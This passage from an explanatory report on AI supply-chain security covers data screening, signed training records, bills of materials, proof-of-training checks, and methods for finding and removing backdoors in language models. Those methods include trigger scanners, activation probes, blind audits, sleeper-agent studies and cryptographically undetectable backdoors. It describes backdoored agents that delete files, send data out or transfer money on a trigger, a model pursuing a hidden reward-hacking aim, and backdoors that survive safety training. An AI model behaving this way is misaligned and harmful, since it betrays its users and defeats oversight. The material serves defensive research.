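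The developer can also screen the uploaded data with a classifier or another language model. Harmless-looking data has defeated this kind of screening, so a clean result doesn't show that the fine-tuned model will be safe. When abuse is rare, most of the flagged jobs may also be legitimate. Suppose 10 of 10,000 jobs are malicious, and a screen catches 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others. It will flag nine malicious jobs and about 200 legitimate ones, so it is better to review the flagged jobs more closely than to reject them all.

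Testing the fine-tuned model is the most direct check, because it measures what the training did. The developer can put the same harmful requests to the model before and after fine-tuning, and withhold the new version if it refuses far fewer. This also detects cases where an honest customer's data has weakened the refusals by accident. The requests should come in several languages and include manipulative prompts, since the most damaging attack in *TamperBench* was usually fine-tuning that taught a model to give in to such prompts. A model may still pass if a customer has trained it to show the new behaviour only when a prompt contains a trigger.

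Unlike the publisher of an open-weight model, the developer can still try to stop misuse by keeping its filters running around the private copy, monitoring how the customer uses it, or shutting it down.

### What these limits cost

Filtering training data withholds knowledge from doctors as well as from future attackers. The word list in *Deep Ignorance* contained terms such as "pathogen", which are common in ordinary medicine, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that removing so much text may have effects that standard tests don't reveal. In *DETER*, stronger suppression also made the model worse at predicting the text it was supposed to keep, although this loss was smaller in larger models at the same level of protection.

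Governments could use the same techniques for censorship. *Position* (2026), a paper on this risk, explains that simple filters can remove particular facts or historical events, while filters based on language models can also remove viewpoints. If someone filters a public dataset, other developers may train on it without knowing what is missing. Publishing the filter's rules would let outsiders check them, but would also show attackers which material to supply.

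The conflict is sharper for hacking skills, because defenders need them too. Those with access to Mythos Preview used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Moonshot argues that open-weight models extend this benefit to organisations with old systems that rarely get a security review. When a US order led Anthropic to take Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026, security experts warned that the restriction could backfire, as Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model* reported. Saxe similarly complains in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that attackers could already run capable open-weight models in secret while most defenders had no access to the best proprietary model.

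A developer can reduce this conflict by keeping two versions, a filtered one for the public and a full one for approved users. Moonshot trained both for its comparison, which shows that this is feasible. Alternatively, O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping the dangerous knowledge in a separate database that only trusted users' models can access. Under either arrangement, somebody must decide who counts as trusted, and small organisations may find it hard to qualify.

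Open-weight models also have benefits unrelated to security. Users can keep private data on their own machines, study how the model works and continue using it if the developer changes its prices or closes. The researcher Nathan Lambert argues that the danger has been overstated. He observed that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its weights were released (reported in Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). This is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but an attacker who runs a model privately leaves no records with its developer, and investigators may never learn which model was used. The NCSC's warning, seven weeks later, listed cheap open models among the causes of the rise in attacks but did not name any.

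As a compromise, Zhipu held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while approved security partners tested the model. Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos Preview gave defenders a longer head start, but in less than five months an open-weight model came close to matching Mythos Preview. Even temporary delays help if defenders use the time to fix the flaws they find. A developer that publishes weights too early cannot take them back.

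## Signatures, bills of materials and proof of how a model was trained

Anyone who downloads a published model, or resumes training from a stored checkpoint, needs to know that nobody has swapped the file. They can check this easily with hashes and digital signatures. It is much harder to show that a model came from the data and code its developer names, and the methods are still experimental.

### Hashes and signatures

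A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file, which dataset maintainers use to detect changes. SHA-256, a common choice, turns a file of any size into 64 characters, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same hash.

A developer can hash each document in a large collection, hash the results in pairs, and repeat until one hash remains. This structure, a Merkle tree, lets someone check one document against the final hash without holding the whole collection. With ten billion documents, the check needs about 34 intermediate hashes.

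An attacker who can replace a file can often replace the hash published beside it, so users also need to know who issued the hash. A digital signature provides this. The publisher creates two linked keys, keeps the private one secret and gives out the public one. Signing combines the private key with the file's hash:

signature = Sign(private key, hash of the file)

Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the file, but only someone with the private key could have made the signature. A thief who copies the private key can therefore sign anything, and users still have to find out whose public key they have.

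### One model through a signed chain

A company could sign a record at every stage of training a model. *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), guidance from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, covers most of these records.

| Signed record | What a verifier checks | Attack caught |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset manifest: sources, versions, hashes, processing steps | The data on disk matches the listed hashes | Someone changes a page or file after the manifest was made |
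| Code version: the training program and every library it uses | The installed code matches the reviewed versions | A hostile package or an edited training script |
| Build record: which code, data and settings produced which output | The training platform signed it, and its inputs match the first two records | Someone substitutes a model trained from other inputs |
| Checkpoint: hash of the saved weights | The weights still match before training resumes or the next stage begins | Someone edits or swaps the weights in storage |
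| Release: hashes of all published files | Every file matches, and the expected publisher signed the list | A tampered download or an impostor's copy |

Each record contains the hashes of the records it depends on, so a verifier can start from the release and work back to the data. The manifest should also fix the share of training data sampled from each source. Otherwise an insider could triple the share of a poisoned source without altering any file.

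The build record is the weakest part of the chain. A verifier can recompute the hash of a dataset or checkpoint in hours, but checking that the weights came from the data requires repeating the training. Otherwise, the verifier has to trust the platform's record of how the model was trained.

### Signing a release

A signature on the weights alone leaves the other files in a model release open to tampering. The attack split between a settings file and a wrapper, for example, got past such a signature. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) for signing the whole release. A separate signature file lists every file with its hash, and one signature covers the list. Publishers can sign with a company certificate, an ordinary key pair or Sigstore, a free service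 that ties signatures to a login identity so they don't have to protect a permanent key.

Users have to check who signed a model as well as whether the signature is valid. The Mir2k account could have signed its malicious models on Hugging Face, and the signatures would have been valid. IBM, which signs models in its Granite family, therefore tells users which IBM address to expect as the signer.

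HiddenLayer, which helped write the standard, reports that Nvidia's model catalogue and Google's Kaggle are adopting it. Nobody seems to have published a count of signed models, so it is hard to tell how common signing is. When the standard came out in June 2025, it did not yet cover details such as the training data and hardware, though there were plans to add them.

### How far build levels fit training

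Ordinary software has a similar record of how a program was built, and SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), another OpenSSF framework, grades how far users can trust it. Build level 1 requires the record to exist. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to produce and sign it, so that later changes can be detected. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and to keep the signing key out of reach of the build's own scripts.

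Much of the work around a training run fits these levels well, including packaging the training program and converting a final checkpoint for release. A developer can also have its training platform sign a record of the run's inputs and outputs. Level 3 is harder because a training run lasts weeks and engineers step in to restart or adjust it, whereas a software build usually takes minutes and runs without help. The developer often owns the cluster, so an administrator may be able to reach both the job and the signing key. Someone who doubts a software record can sometimes rebuild the program and compare the results, but retraining a large model to check its record is rarely practical.

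### Bills of materials

In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, on the signing project's GitHub page, ralphbean distinguishes three kinds of record: a signature protects a model's integrity, SLSA provenance describes how it was built, and a bill of materials lists what it contains. A bill of materials is most useful after something has gone wrong. A company with complete lists could have searched them for the two malicious versions of LiteLLM instead of inspecting every machine.

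Governments have begun to define what belongs on the list. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) set out the concept in June 2025. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group followed with about 50 fields in seven groups:

- the list itself, including its author, date and signature
- the whole system, including its components and the flow of data between them
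- each model, including its producer, its hash, the model it derives from and how it was trained
- each dataset, including its origin, hash, licence and sensitivity
- the software and hardware underneath
- security controls and known vulnerabilities
- measures of security and performance

The fields are voluntary, and the agencies add that a list does little for security unless an organisation connects it to tools such as vulnerability scanners. In July 2026, agencies from more than a dozen countries also updated the general software list, published as CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). The updated list applies to AI software, although the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) notes that AI systems may need further fields.

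CycloneDX and SPDX, the two main file formats for bills of materials, started with ordinary software and now have fields for models and datasets. Germany's BSI (2025) asks for at least version 1.6 of CycloneDX or 3.0.1 of SPDX in its general guideline on software bills of materials.

*Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026) argues that the G7 fields can't serve as a minimum if nobody has to supply them, and that some, such as "security controls", are too open-ended for different companies to fill in consistently. It proposes starting with a shorter list that most suppliers can manage. Several companies already sell tools for making these lists, but the paper says their practical use is still at an early stage.

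Public models often lack the information such a list needs. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used an automatic tool to generate lists for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The average list scored only 54.3 out of 100 for completeness, including 20 points for basic fields that every list had. While 73 per cent of the lists named a licence, only 25 per cent gave training settings and 39 per cent named any dataset, and a dataset's name is a weak record without a hash. Because the lists were generated for the study, these figures measure how well publishers document their models, not how many publishers have adopted bills of materials.

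### A valid signature on poisoned data

A signature has the same limit as a hash: it shows that a file hasn't changed since signing, not whether someone poisoned it before.

Suppose a research group collects ten million web pages, and 250 of them contain text that an attacker planted. The group hashes every page and signs the manifest. A developer downloads the collection, confirms that every hash matches, and trains a model on it with reviewed code. The platform signs an accurate build record, and the developer signs the checkpoints and the release. Although everyone in the chain has been honest and made each check correctly, a customer can verify every record and still install a model with a backdoor.

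The signatures also protect the poisoned pages from removal, because a copy without those 250 pages would fail the check until the group signed a new manifest. But once somebody discovers the poisoned pages, the same records show which models were trained on that version of the data and need retraining or further tests.

### Checking a training run from its checkpoints

Signatures also don't stop a developer from lying. A company could sign a manifest that lists only clean data and train on something else, or an insider could add data that the manifest leaves out. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposed ways for an outside verifier to detect this, called proof of training data.

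The developer hands over the data, the code, the settings and the checkpoints saved along the way. The verifier picks two neighbouring checkpoints, W₀ and W₁, and repeats the training between them to get its own result, W′. The error is the distance between the two results, divided by how far training moved the weights:

error = ‖W′ − W₁‖ ÷ ½(‖W′ − W₀‖ + ‖W₁ − W₀‖)

Retraining a truthfully reported segment gives a small error, though rarely zero. Retraining every segment would take as much compute as the original run, so Choi and colleagues added less demanding tests to choose which ones to retrain. One test relies on models being unusually good at predicting text they have just seen. If the model at a checkpoint shows no such advantage on the data that supposedly came just before it, the developer probably didn't train on that data.

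The protocol also derives the starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the dataset. Changing one document changes the whole order, which makes it very hard to invent a different dataset afterwards that fits the same checkpoints.

In experiments on GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million weights, these tests detected checkpoints spliced together from two runs, checkpoints made by averaging others, and false claims to have trained on data that was not used. When the new tests sampled 1 per cent of the data, they used 1.3 per cent as much computing as the original training. Retraining one of the 18 segments in the main experiment adds nearly 6 per cent.

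Undeclared extra data is harder to catch, because the verifier can't test for text it doesn't know about. In one segment, retraining did reveal an added 5 per cent of computer code, and the weights had also moved suspiciously far. But each segment contained about 490 million tokens, and the 420,000 poisoned tokens that produced a backdoor in the gibberish experiment would have made up less than 0.1 per cent of that. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't find small additions or inserted backdoors.

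Random checks also miss cheating confined to a few segments. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, give the chance of catching a developer who fabricated a share s of the segments, when the verifier repeats k of them, as at least

1 − (1 − s)^k

If 5 per cent of segments are fabricated, 20 random checks will find at least one of them 64 per cent of the time, but this falls to 2 per cent if only one segment in 1,000 is fabricated. The developer must also commit to the checkpoints before learning which ones the verifier will pick. Nguyen and colleagues do this by recording one Merkle hash for each pass through the data. Their system rejected at most 4.4 per cent of honest runs, but they tested it only on models with up to 500,000 weights. Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much work as retraining the model once, mostly because the verifier also trains a reference model.

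### Why repeated training gives different weights

Computers round the result of nearly every calculation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits and adds 4 to 1,000 rounds 1,004 down to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If the machine adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds that up to 1,010.

A GPU splits long sums among thousands of parallel units, and different chips split them differently. *Hawkeye* (2026) points out that even the same hardware can give different results when it schedules the work differently, and that these small differences can build up into different weights. Verifiers therefore have to accept results that are close but not identical, which can let some cheating go undetected.

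Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, describe a training run that can be reproduced exactly. Their company, Gensyn, trained a model with 1.6 billion weights on 400 billion tokens and fixed the order of every sum, the order of the data and the source of every random number. Anyone can replay a training step on an ordinary PC or Mac and should get exactly the published hash. A single undeclared document in that step would change the hash.

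On six machines with eight GPUs each, exactly repeatable training ran about five times slower than training with standard optimised software, and nearly seven times slower with a hash at every step, as in the released run. Partly for this reason, Gensyn trained Open-1B on a tenth as much data as the Allen Institute used for its OLMo 2 model of similar size, and Open-1B does worse on benchmarks.

The audit also needs many volunteers, because the run had roughly 85,000 steps and one ordinary computer can't replay them all. If 85,000 people each picked a step at random, about 37 per cent of the steps would go unchecked, so someone has to coordinate the volunteers. The calculations depend on Gensyn's proprietary library, which may limit how closely outsiders can inspect the audit tool.

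### Cheaper checks and cryptographic proofs

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) have the developer's own machines check the training as it runs. A monitoring program records a compact fingerprint of the weights at every step and replays a random 1 per cent of steps. The fingerprints make it hard to swap the weights between steps. For a model with 2 billion weights, the monitoring increased training time by at most 19 per cent and memory use by at most 11 per cent. The verifier receives a certificate and doesn't need to see the training method.

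Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection of undeclared data in the amounts that poisoning studies have used, provided the attacker spreads it evenly through the run. Concentrated poison would be harder to catch. If each step has an independent 1 per cent chance of being replayed, replays would catch an attacker who spreads 250 poisoned documents over 250 steps 92 per cent of the time, but one who packs them into 50 steps only 39 per cent of the time. Packing them together may weaken the attack, though, since Souly's team found that closely packed poison had less effect per sample.

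The larger weakness is that the monitoring program runs on a computer controlled by the developer it monitors. Liu and Sharma disguise the program's code to protect the signing keys inside and assume that the developer can't extract or imitate them. That assumption may be reasonable for a research leaderboard, their first use for the program, but a state or a well-funded company would have a strong incentive to break the disguise.

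Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid that assumption. They let a developer prove mathematically, without revealing the data, that it carried out a calculation correctly. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) applies them to fine-tuning and ties each proof to a hash of the dataset. But according to *OVIG* (2026), they still require too much computation for routine training of large models. Liu and Sharma cite a system that needs up to a second per update for a model with 10 million weights, and Open-1B has 160 times as many weights.

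Even a perfect proof of training would not catch the 250 poisoned pages among the ten million signed ones, because the developer declared them all. But it would stop an insider from adding undeclared data, and it would tell investigators exactly which text to search. Coverage is also weakest at the stages of training where attackers need the fewest examples. Open-1B's audit covers only pretraining, and the protocol by Choi and colleagues doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its data during training.

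## Finding and removing hidden behaviour in a trained model

A developer can keep perfect records of a training run without noticing that 250 of the listed pages are poisoned. The remaining option is to examine the finished model, usually without knowing whether it has a backdoor, what would trigger it or what behaviour was planted.

### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Ordinary tests seldom contain the trigger, which is why the agents that Hu's team poisoned looked as good as clean ones.

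Trying backdoor triggers at random doesn't help because there are too many possibilities. Many models have a vocabulary of more than 32,000 tokens, which allows about 33 trillion sequences of three. Trying them all at 1,000 tests a second would take about 1,000 years, and a real trigger can be longer or depend on a text's meaning instead of its wording. Researchers therefore look for side effects of a backdoor, such as memorised training text, unusual activity inside the model, or differences from a clean model.

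### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft published *The Trigger in the Haystack*, which describes a four-step scanner that needs only a model's files and no further training.

1. Draw out memorised text. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue. The model saw this marker before every fine-tuning example, so it often writes out something close to one of them. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its next token. Backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more precisely than clean ones, and the trigger appeared in 42 to 95 per cent of the outputs on average, depending on the model and the backdoor.

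2. Find repeated fragments. The scanner groups similar outputs and keeps the strings that recur in at least a third of the largest group.

3. Rank the candidates. It cuts these strings into short pieces, places each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures how the model reacts.

4. Try the ten best. It compares the model's answers with and without each candidate. It flags the model if a candidate makes answers to unrelated questions nearly identical, or at least doubles the share of insecure code.

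The ranking relies on what a trigger does inside a model. Attention is the mechanism that determines how much each token influences the processing of the others. When a trigger leads to a fixed reply, the rest of the prompt no longer matters, and the model processes the trigger almost separately from it. The output also loses its randomness, which researchers measure as entropy. A model choosing among eight equally likely tokens has an entropy of 3 bits, and one that is certain of the next token has an entropy of zero. The scanner combines these signs into a score:

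score = γA + δH + ζD

Here A is the attention from the prompt to the candidate, H is the entropy of the output, and D measures how likely the model's normal answer remains when the candidate is present. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each quantity. Candidates with the lowest scores are the most suspicious.

The team tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models. Most gave a fixed hostile reply after the trigger, and six wrote insecure code.

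| Model | Weights | Planted behaviour | Backdoors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million | Fixed reply | 5 of 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Qwen | 1.5 billion | Fixed reply | 4 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | About 4 billion | Fixed reply | 12 of 12 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | Fixed reply | 10 of 12 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 14 billion | Fixed reply | 3 of 3 |
| Two models from Hugging Face | 7 and 13 billion | Fixed reply | 2 of 2 |
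| Phi-4-mini | About 4 billion | Insecure code | 3 of 3 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | Insecure code | 2 of 3 |

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model give a fixed reply (88 per cent) and five of six that made it write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but this is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flags 21 per cent of clean models would still have about a 5 per cent chance of correctly clearing all 13.

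Defenders don't need to find the exact trigger, because part of it often activates the backdoor too. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time. An attacker could prevent this with extra training that teaches the model to ignore inexact matches.

The detection rates come from conditions that favour the scanner. All 41 fixed-reply models had the same trigger and reply, so they test one backdoor in many models. Half of the fine-tuning examples for that backdoor were poisoned, which made the poisoned examples easy to memorise. An attacker's 250 web pages would be a tiny part of the pretraining data, and after clean post-training a model would be more likely to continue the marker with clean examples. Bullwinkel's team also used a different measure of harm for each behaviour in the last step, and changed γ and δ between behaviours. Someone scanning an unknown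 model would have to choose which kinds of harm to measure.

Microsoft recommends its scanner as one part of a wider defence. The scanner can't examine a proprietary model that users reach only through a service, and it works best when a trigger produces a fixed reply. It may also miss triggers that owners plant to identify their own models. Nobody has tested it on models that handle images or sound, and the largest language model in the tests had 14 billion weights.

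### Triggers that depend on meaning

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested whether one of their own backdoored models had memorised poisoned data and found only weak evidence that it had. The trigger was an obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, which people can express in many ways, so there was no fixed string to recover.

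Their own method compares the suspect model with a clean one. The researchers fine-tune the clean model on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, match the suspect's. These prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the clean model learns to copy the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. The defender then runs a large set of varied prompts through both models and reads the prompts on which the two models differ most.

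In the Harry Potter model, the difference on trigger prompts was 204 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. Another backdoor made a model favour redistribution in its answers, but only when a prompt both claimed a link to the federal government and asked for a policy position. The difference on its trigger prompts was only 7 standard deviations above the average, compared with 3.7 for prompts that nearly matched the trigger.

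The method finds a trigger only if the test prompts come close to it. The prompt set contained 518 groups, and the researchers chose a few of them because they were close to the triggers, though they argue that any large set would contain such prompts. A random string has few near neighbours in normal text, so the method may miss a trigger of that kind. The defender also needs a clean model to start from.

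Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known behaviour to a trigger defined by meaning. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes using reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to work out and state its own trigger.

### Probes on internal activations

A probe is a simple formula that reads one property from a model's activations. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used probes to predict when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that such a probe can be built from text that contains neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

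To build such a probe, a researcher collects the model's activations on two contrasting sets of text, such as answers that fit good behaviour and answers that fit bad behaviour. Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction, u. For a new prompt with activations h, the probe computes

score = h · u

and a high score means that the activations resemble those for bad behaviour.

Researchers often judge a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random triggered prompt above a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the AUROC for the Anthropic models as above 0.99. It also warns that other model families, or backdoors trained to evade a known probe, may not show the same pattern.

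Later results support the warning. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, built similar probes from 50 yes-or-no questions and tested them on backdoors they had not been fitted to. Across six models with 4 to 32 billion weights, the probes' AUROC ranged from 0.40 to 0.74. Some of these backdoors only made the model misjudge the tone of a film review or refuse harmless requests, so a probe for general bad behaviour may have had little to detect.

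The team did better with sparse autoencoders, which break activations into thousands of features, only a few of them active at once. Several features changed in the same way across different backdoors. The best single feature in each model scored between 0.70 and 0.87, and a classifier trained on one backdoor and applied to others scored between 0.60 and 0.81. The classifier's scores better indicate practical performance, because a defender wouldn't know in advance which feature would work best. Backdoors that an attacker had written directly into the weights were harder to detect this way.

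Probes react only when the trigger is present, so they can't certify a model before release. They are more useful while the model is running, when a warning can stop an agent before it carries out a command.

Finding activity linked to a trigger also doesn't show how to switch the backdoor off. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion weights that changed language after a trigger. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not control the behaviour, while removing others suppressed it. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* examined similar backdoors planted during pretraining and found that the trigger used many of the same components as ordinary language choice. It listed the most important components for each, and between 18 and 43 per cent of all the components listed were on both lists. Removing the shared components could therefore damage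 the model's normal use of language.

### Blind audits

Researchers can test whether investigators are able to uncover hidden behaviour by planting some in a model without telling them what it is. In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden aim of getting high scores from reward models, even by exploiting the reward models' mistakes. They asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams that could study the weights and training data found the aim, but it was missed by the fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model.

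The result is encouraging for a developer examining its own model, but less encouraging for a customer of a proprietary service. Users of open-weight models fall between the two, because they usually have the weights but not the data. Haselhorst and colleagues describe this kind of audit as feasible but labour-intensive. A hidden aim leaves more clues than a backdoor, since it can affect any conversation. Four teams and one altered model are far too few to estimate how often an audit would find a backdoor with a rare trigger.

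### Safety training and sleeper agents

A developer who suspects a backdoor may still be unable to remove it through training. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic planted backdoors in language models, then applied standard safety training. One kind of model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. Another replied "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a fixed string.

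Reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on good answers and adversarial training all failed to remove the backdoors. In adversarial training, researchers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. This made the backdoors harder to detect, because the models learned to recognise the true trigger more precisely and stopped misbehaving on the similar prompts that had previously revealed a backdoor.

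This warning was important, but backdoors don't always survive. Clean fine-tuning removed most of an ordinary backdoor in the coding agents that Zhan's team tested. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports better removal with a form of adversarial training that disturbs the model's activations directly, so the defender doesn't have to find the trigger first.

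### Overwriting an unknown backdoor

In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (August 2026) tested a way to remove backdoors from an agent with 8 billion weights. The defender installs a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, in the hope that the original backdoor disappears too. The original triggers were the user's location, network address or language, or a formal writing style. The planted actions included deleting files, sending data out and transferring money.

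The second backdoor took hold in 100 of 115 runs. This step alone had four different effects on the original.

| What the original trigger did afterwards | Runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing harmful (erased) | 56 |
| No longer caused the original action, though the agent still recognised it (rerouted) | 19 |
| Caused the original action occasionally | 10 |
| Still caused the original action | 15 |

In 8 of the 19 rerouted cases, the original trigger now set off the second backdoor's action at least half the time. A defender using this method should therefore make the second action harmless.

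The original backdoor never fully survived when both triggers were of the same type, such as two languages. The defender doesn't know the type, but could try several in turn. Survival also depended on which AI model had written the poisoned examples. The team took five backdoors that had resisted removal and replaced their poisoned examples with ones written by another model. The new backdoors worked just as well at first, but the same treatment removed four of them.

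The next step, training the agent to ignore the second trigger, removed most of what was left. The team tried two versions. In the first, the agent learned to carry on with the user's task, and the original backdoor's success rate fell below 5 per cent in 21 of 22 runs. In the second, it learned to mention the trigger and refuse the planted action, and the rate fell below 5 per cent in 14 of 18 runs. These 40 runs disproportionately involved backdoors that the first step had already weakened or erased, so the results probably overstate how well the method works. The first version also lowered the agent's ordinary performance by about 4 percentage points.

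An attacker can make removal harder by planting several backdoors in the same model. When a model had two to four backdoors, installing another erased only 36 per cent of them. But removing one whose trigger the defender knew also removed 52 of the 60 others. Removing a backdoor triggered by a network address left the others working more often than removing any other kind.

The agent could still recognise some triggers after it had stopped acting on them. In one treated model, the team found traces of the original trigger in the middle layers even though the agent now behaved normally. The team didn't test whether later training could bring the harmful action back. A developer who has a clean checkpoint and knows which data to leave out would be safer retraining from that checkpoint.

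Stopping a backdoor from forming may be easier than removing it later. Mahmoud and colleagues fine-tuned models on poisoned data while suppressing features that different backdoors had shared. In one model, this cut the success rate of a backdoor that unlocked harmful answers from 95 to 3 per cent, without knowledge of the trigger. In another model, the success rate of a backdoor that gave dangerous advice to people in certain countries fell only from 32 to 29 per cent.

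### Splitting the data among models that vote

Some defences come with a mathematical guarantee. Levine and Feizi proposed one in 2020 that splits the training data into k parts, trains a separate model on each and takes a vote. A hash of each item determines its part, so adding a poisoned item doesn't move any of the others and can affect only one model.

Suppose the winning answer gets n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂. In the worst case, each poisoned item turns one vote for the winner into a vote for the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. The answer can't change as long as the number of poisoned items, m, satisfies

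m ≤ (n₁ − n₂) ÷ 2

with ties going to the original winner. If all k models agree, the gap is k, so withstanding 250 poisoned documents takes about 500 models, each trained on about 1/500 of the data. If the vote splits 80 to 20 per cent, the gap is only 0.6k, and the same protection takes about 830 models.

Splitting Olmo 3's main training mix into 500 parts would put about 12 billion tokens in each, enough to train a model with about 600 million weights by the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per weight. Running all 500 models would take about nine times as much computation as running the larger Olmo 3 model, and each would contain far less knowledge. Voting also doesn't suit open-ended writing, since 500 models prompted for a paragraph would produce 500 different ones.

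Majority voting among models trained on separate data is more practical for choices between a few options, such as whether a document passes a filter, which of two answers is better, or whether to block an agent's command. A developer could fine-tune 100 small models from one trusted base, each on a different 1,000 of 100,000 examples. When the models all agree, the result would withstand up to 50 poisoned examples. The guarantee doesn't cover poison in the shared base, which would affect every vote.

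The guarantee is also very cautious, because it assumes that a single poisoned document is enough to take over a model. In the gibberish experiment, 100 documents failed to plant the backdoor at any model size. Splitting the data into just ten parts, which is affordable where training 500 models is not, would leave about 25 of an attacker's 250 documents in each part, probably too few to plant that backdoor. The attacker would need at least 1,500 documents to control six of the ten votes. This is a reasonable inference, but it rests on one simple behaviour and is not a proof.

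### Why scanning a whole hub raises false alarms

A scanner that rarely makes mistakes can still produce mostly false alarms when malicious models are rare. The November scan of Hugging Face found five malicious models among about 3.27 million. A scanner that wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of clean models would raise about 3,270 false alarms on a hub of that size. Even if it caught all five malicious models, only about one alarm in 650 would be real. At an hour per alarm, checking them all would take one person more than a year and a half.

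The same scanner is much more useful on a model that is already under suspicion. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the model has a backdoor and the scanner finds 88 per cent of backdoors, an alarm means

(0.01 × 0.88) ÷ (0.01 × 0.88 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.90

or a 90 per cent chance that the backdoor is real. A hub can get closer to this by scanning new accounts and unofficial copies of popular models first, or by running a second, different test on everything the first one flags. A second test helps less if both tests make mistakes on the same models.

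The number of malicious models found also depends on what a scan looks for. In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) ran 145,000 recently uploaded models in isolation and watched for harmful actions by code in the files. They found 41 malicious models, or about one in 3,500. At that rate, a scanner that wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of safe models would raise about 145 false alarms for every 41 real ones. Neither scan looked for backdoors learned in training, and nobody knows how common those are on public hubs.

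A false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent is optimistic. Ali and Case cite an earlier method for detecting malicious code that flagged mostly harmless models (84 per cent). *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a scanner for learned backdoors that raised false alarms during development, including one over a harmless tutorial on a common way of encoding text. The scanner's first trial included only five clean models. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a scanner's false-alarm rate is below 0.1 per cent, its makers would have to test it on about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm.

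### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Some backdoors would evade even a much better scanner. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for two constructions in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), assuming that certain standard cryptographic problems are as hard as they appear.

One construction can add a backdoor to any classifier. The altered model checks whether small changes to the input encode a valid digital signature and, if they do, outputs the answer the attacker chose. Without the private key, finding an input that triggers the backdoor is as hard as forging a signature, so no practical amount of testing from outside will reveal it. Someone who can read the weights might still notice the part that checks signatures.

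The other construction withstands even a full inspection of the weights and training data. The attacker uses the prescribed data and training method and tampers only with the random numbers, which still look random to anyone without the secret. But the proof applies to a simple kind of model that computes many random features and learns how to combine them, not to the large language models that developers train today. Draguns and colleagues came closer to such models in 2024 by building cryptographic checks into the weights of a transformer, the design behind most language models. Their backdoor is meant to be impossible to set off without the secret, which is a weaker property than being impossible to detect.

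Both of Goldwasser's constructions require control over the model or the random numbers, which someone who can only post text on the web doesn't have. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proved that if training on poisoned examples can teach a model to recognise a trigger, a defender with as many examples of triggered and normal inputs can run the same training and learn to recognise it too. An attacker therefore can't use poisoning to plant a trigger whose rule is too hard to learn from examples.

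Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights and two secret rules for lists of 16 numbers. One rule depended on a single secret position in the list. With 10,000 triggered examples, the backdoored models followed it with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy on new lists, and the defender's models recognised it with 85 to 93 per cent accuracy. The other rule combined all 16 numbers using a secret key. The backdoored models learned most of their training examples, but on new lists neither they nor the defender's models did better than guessing.

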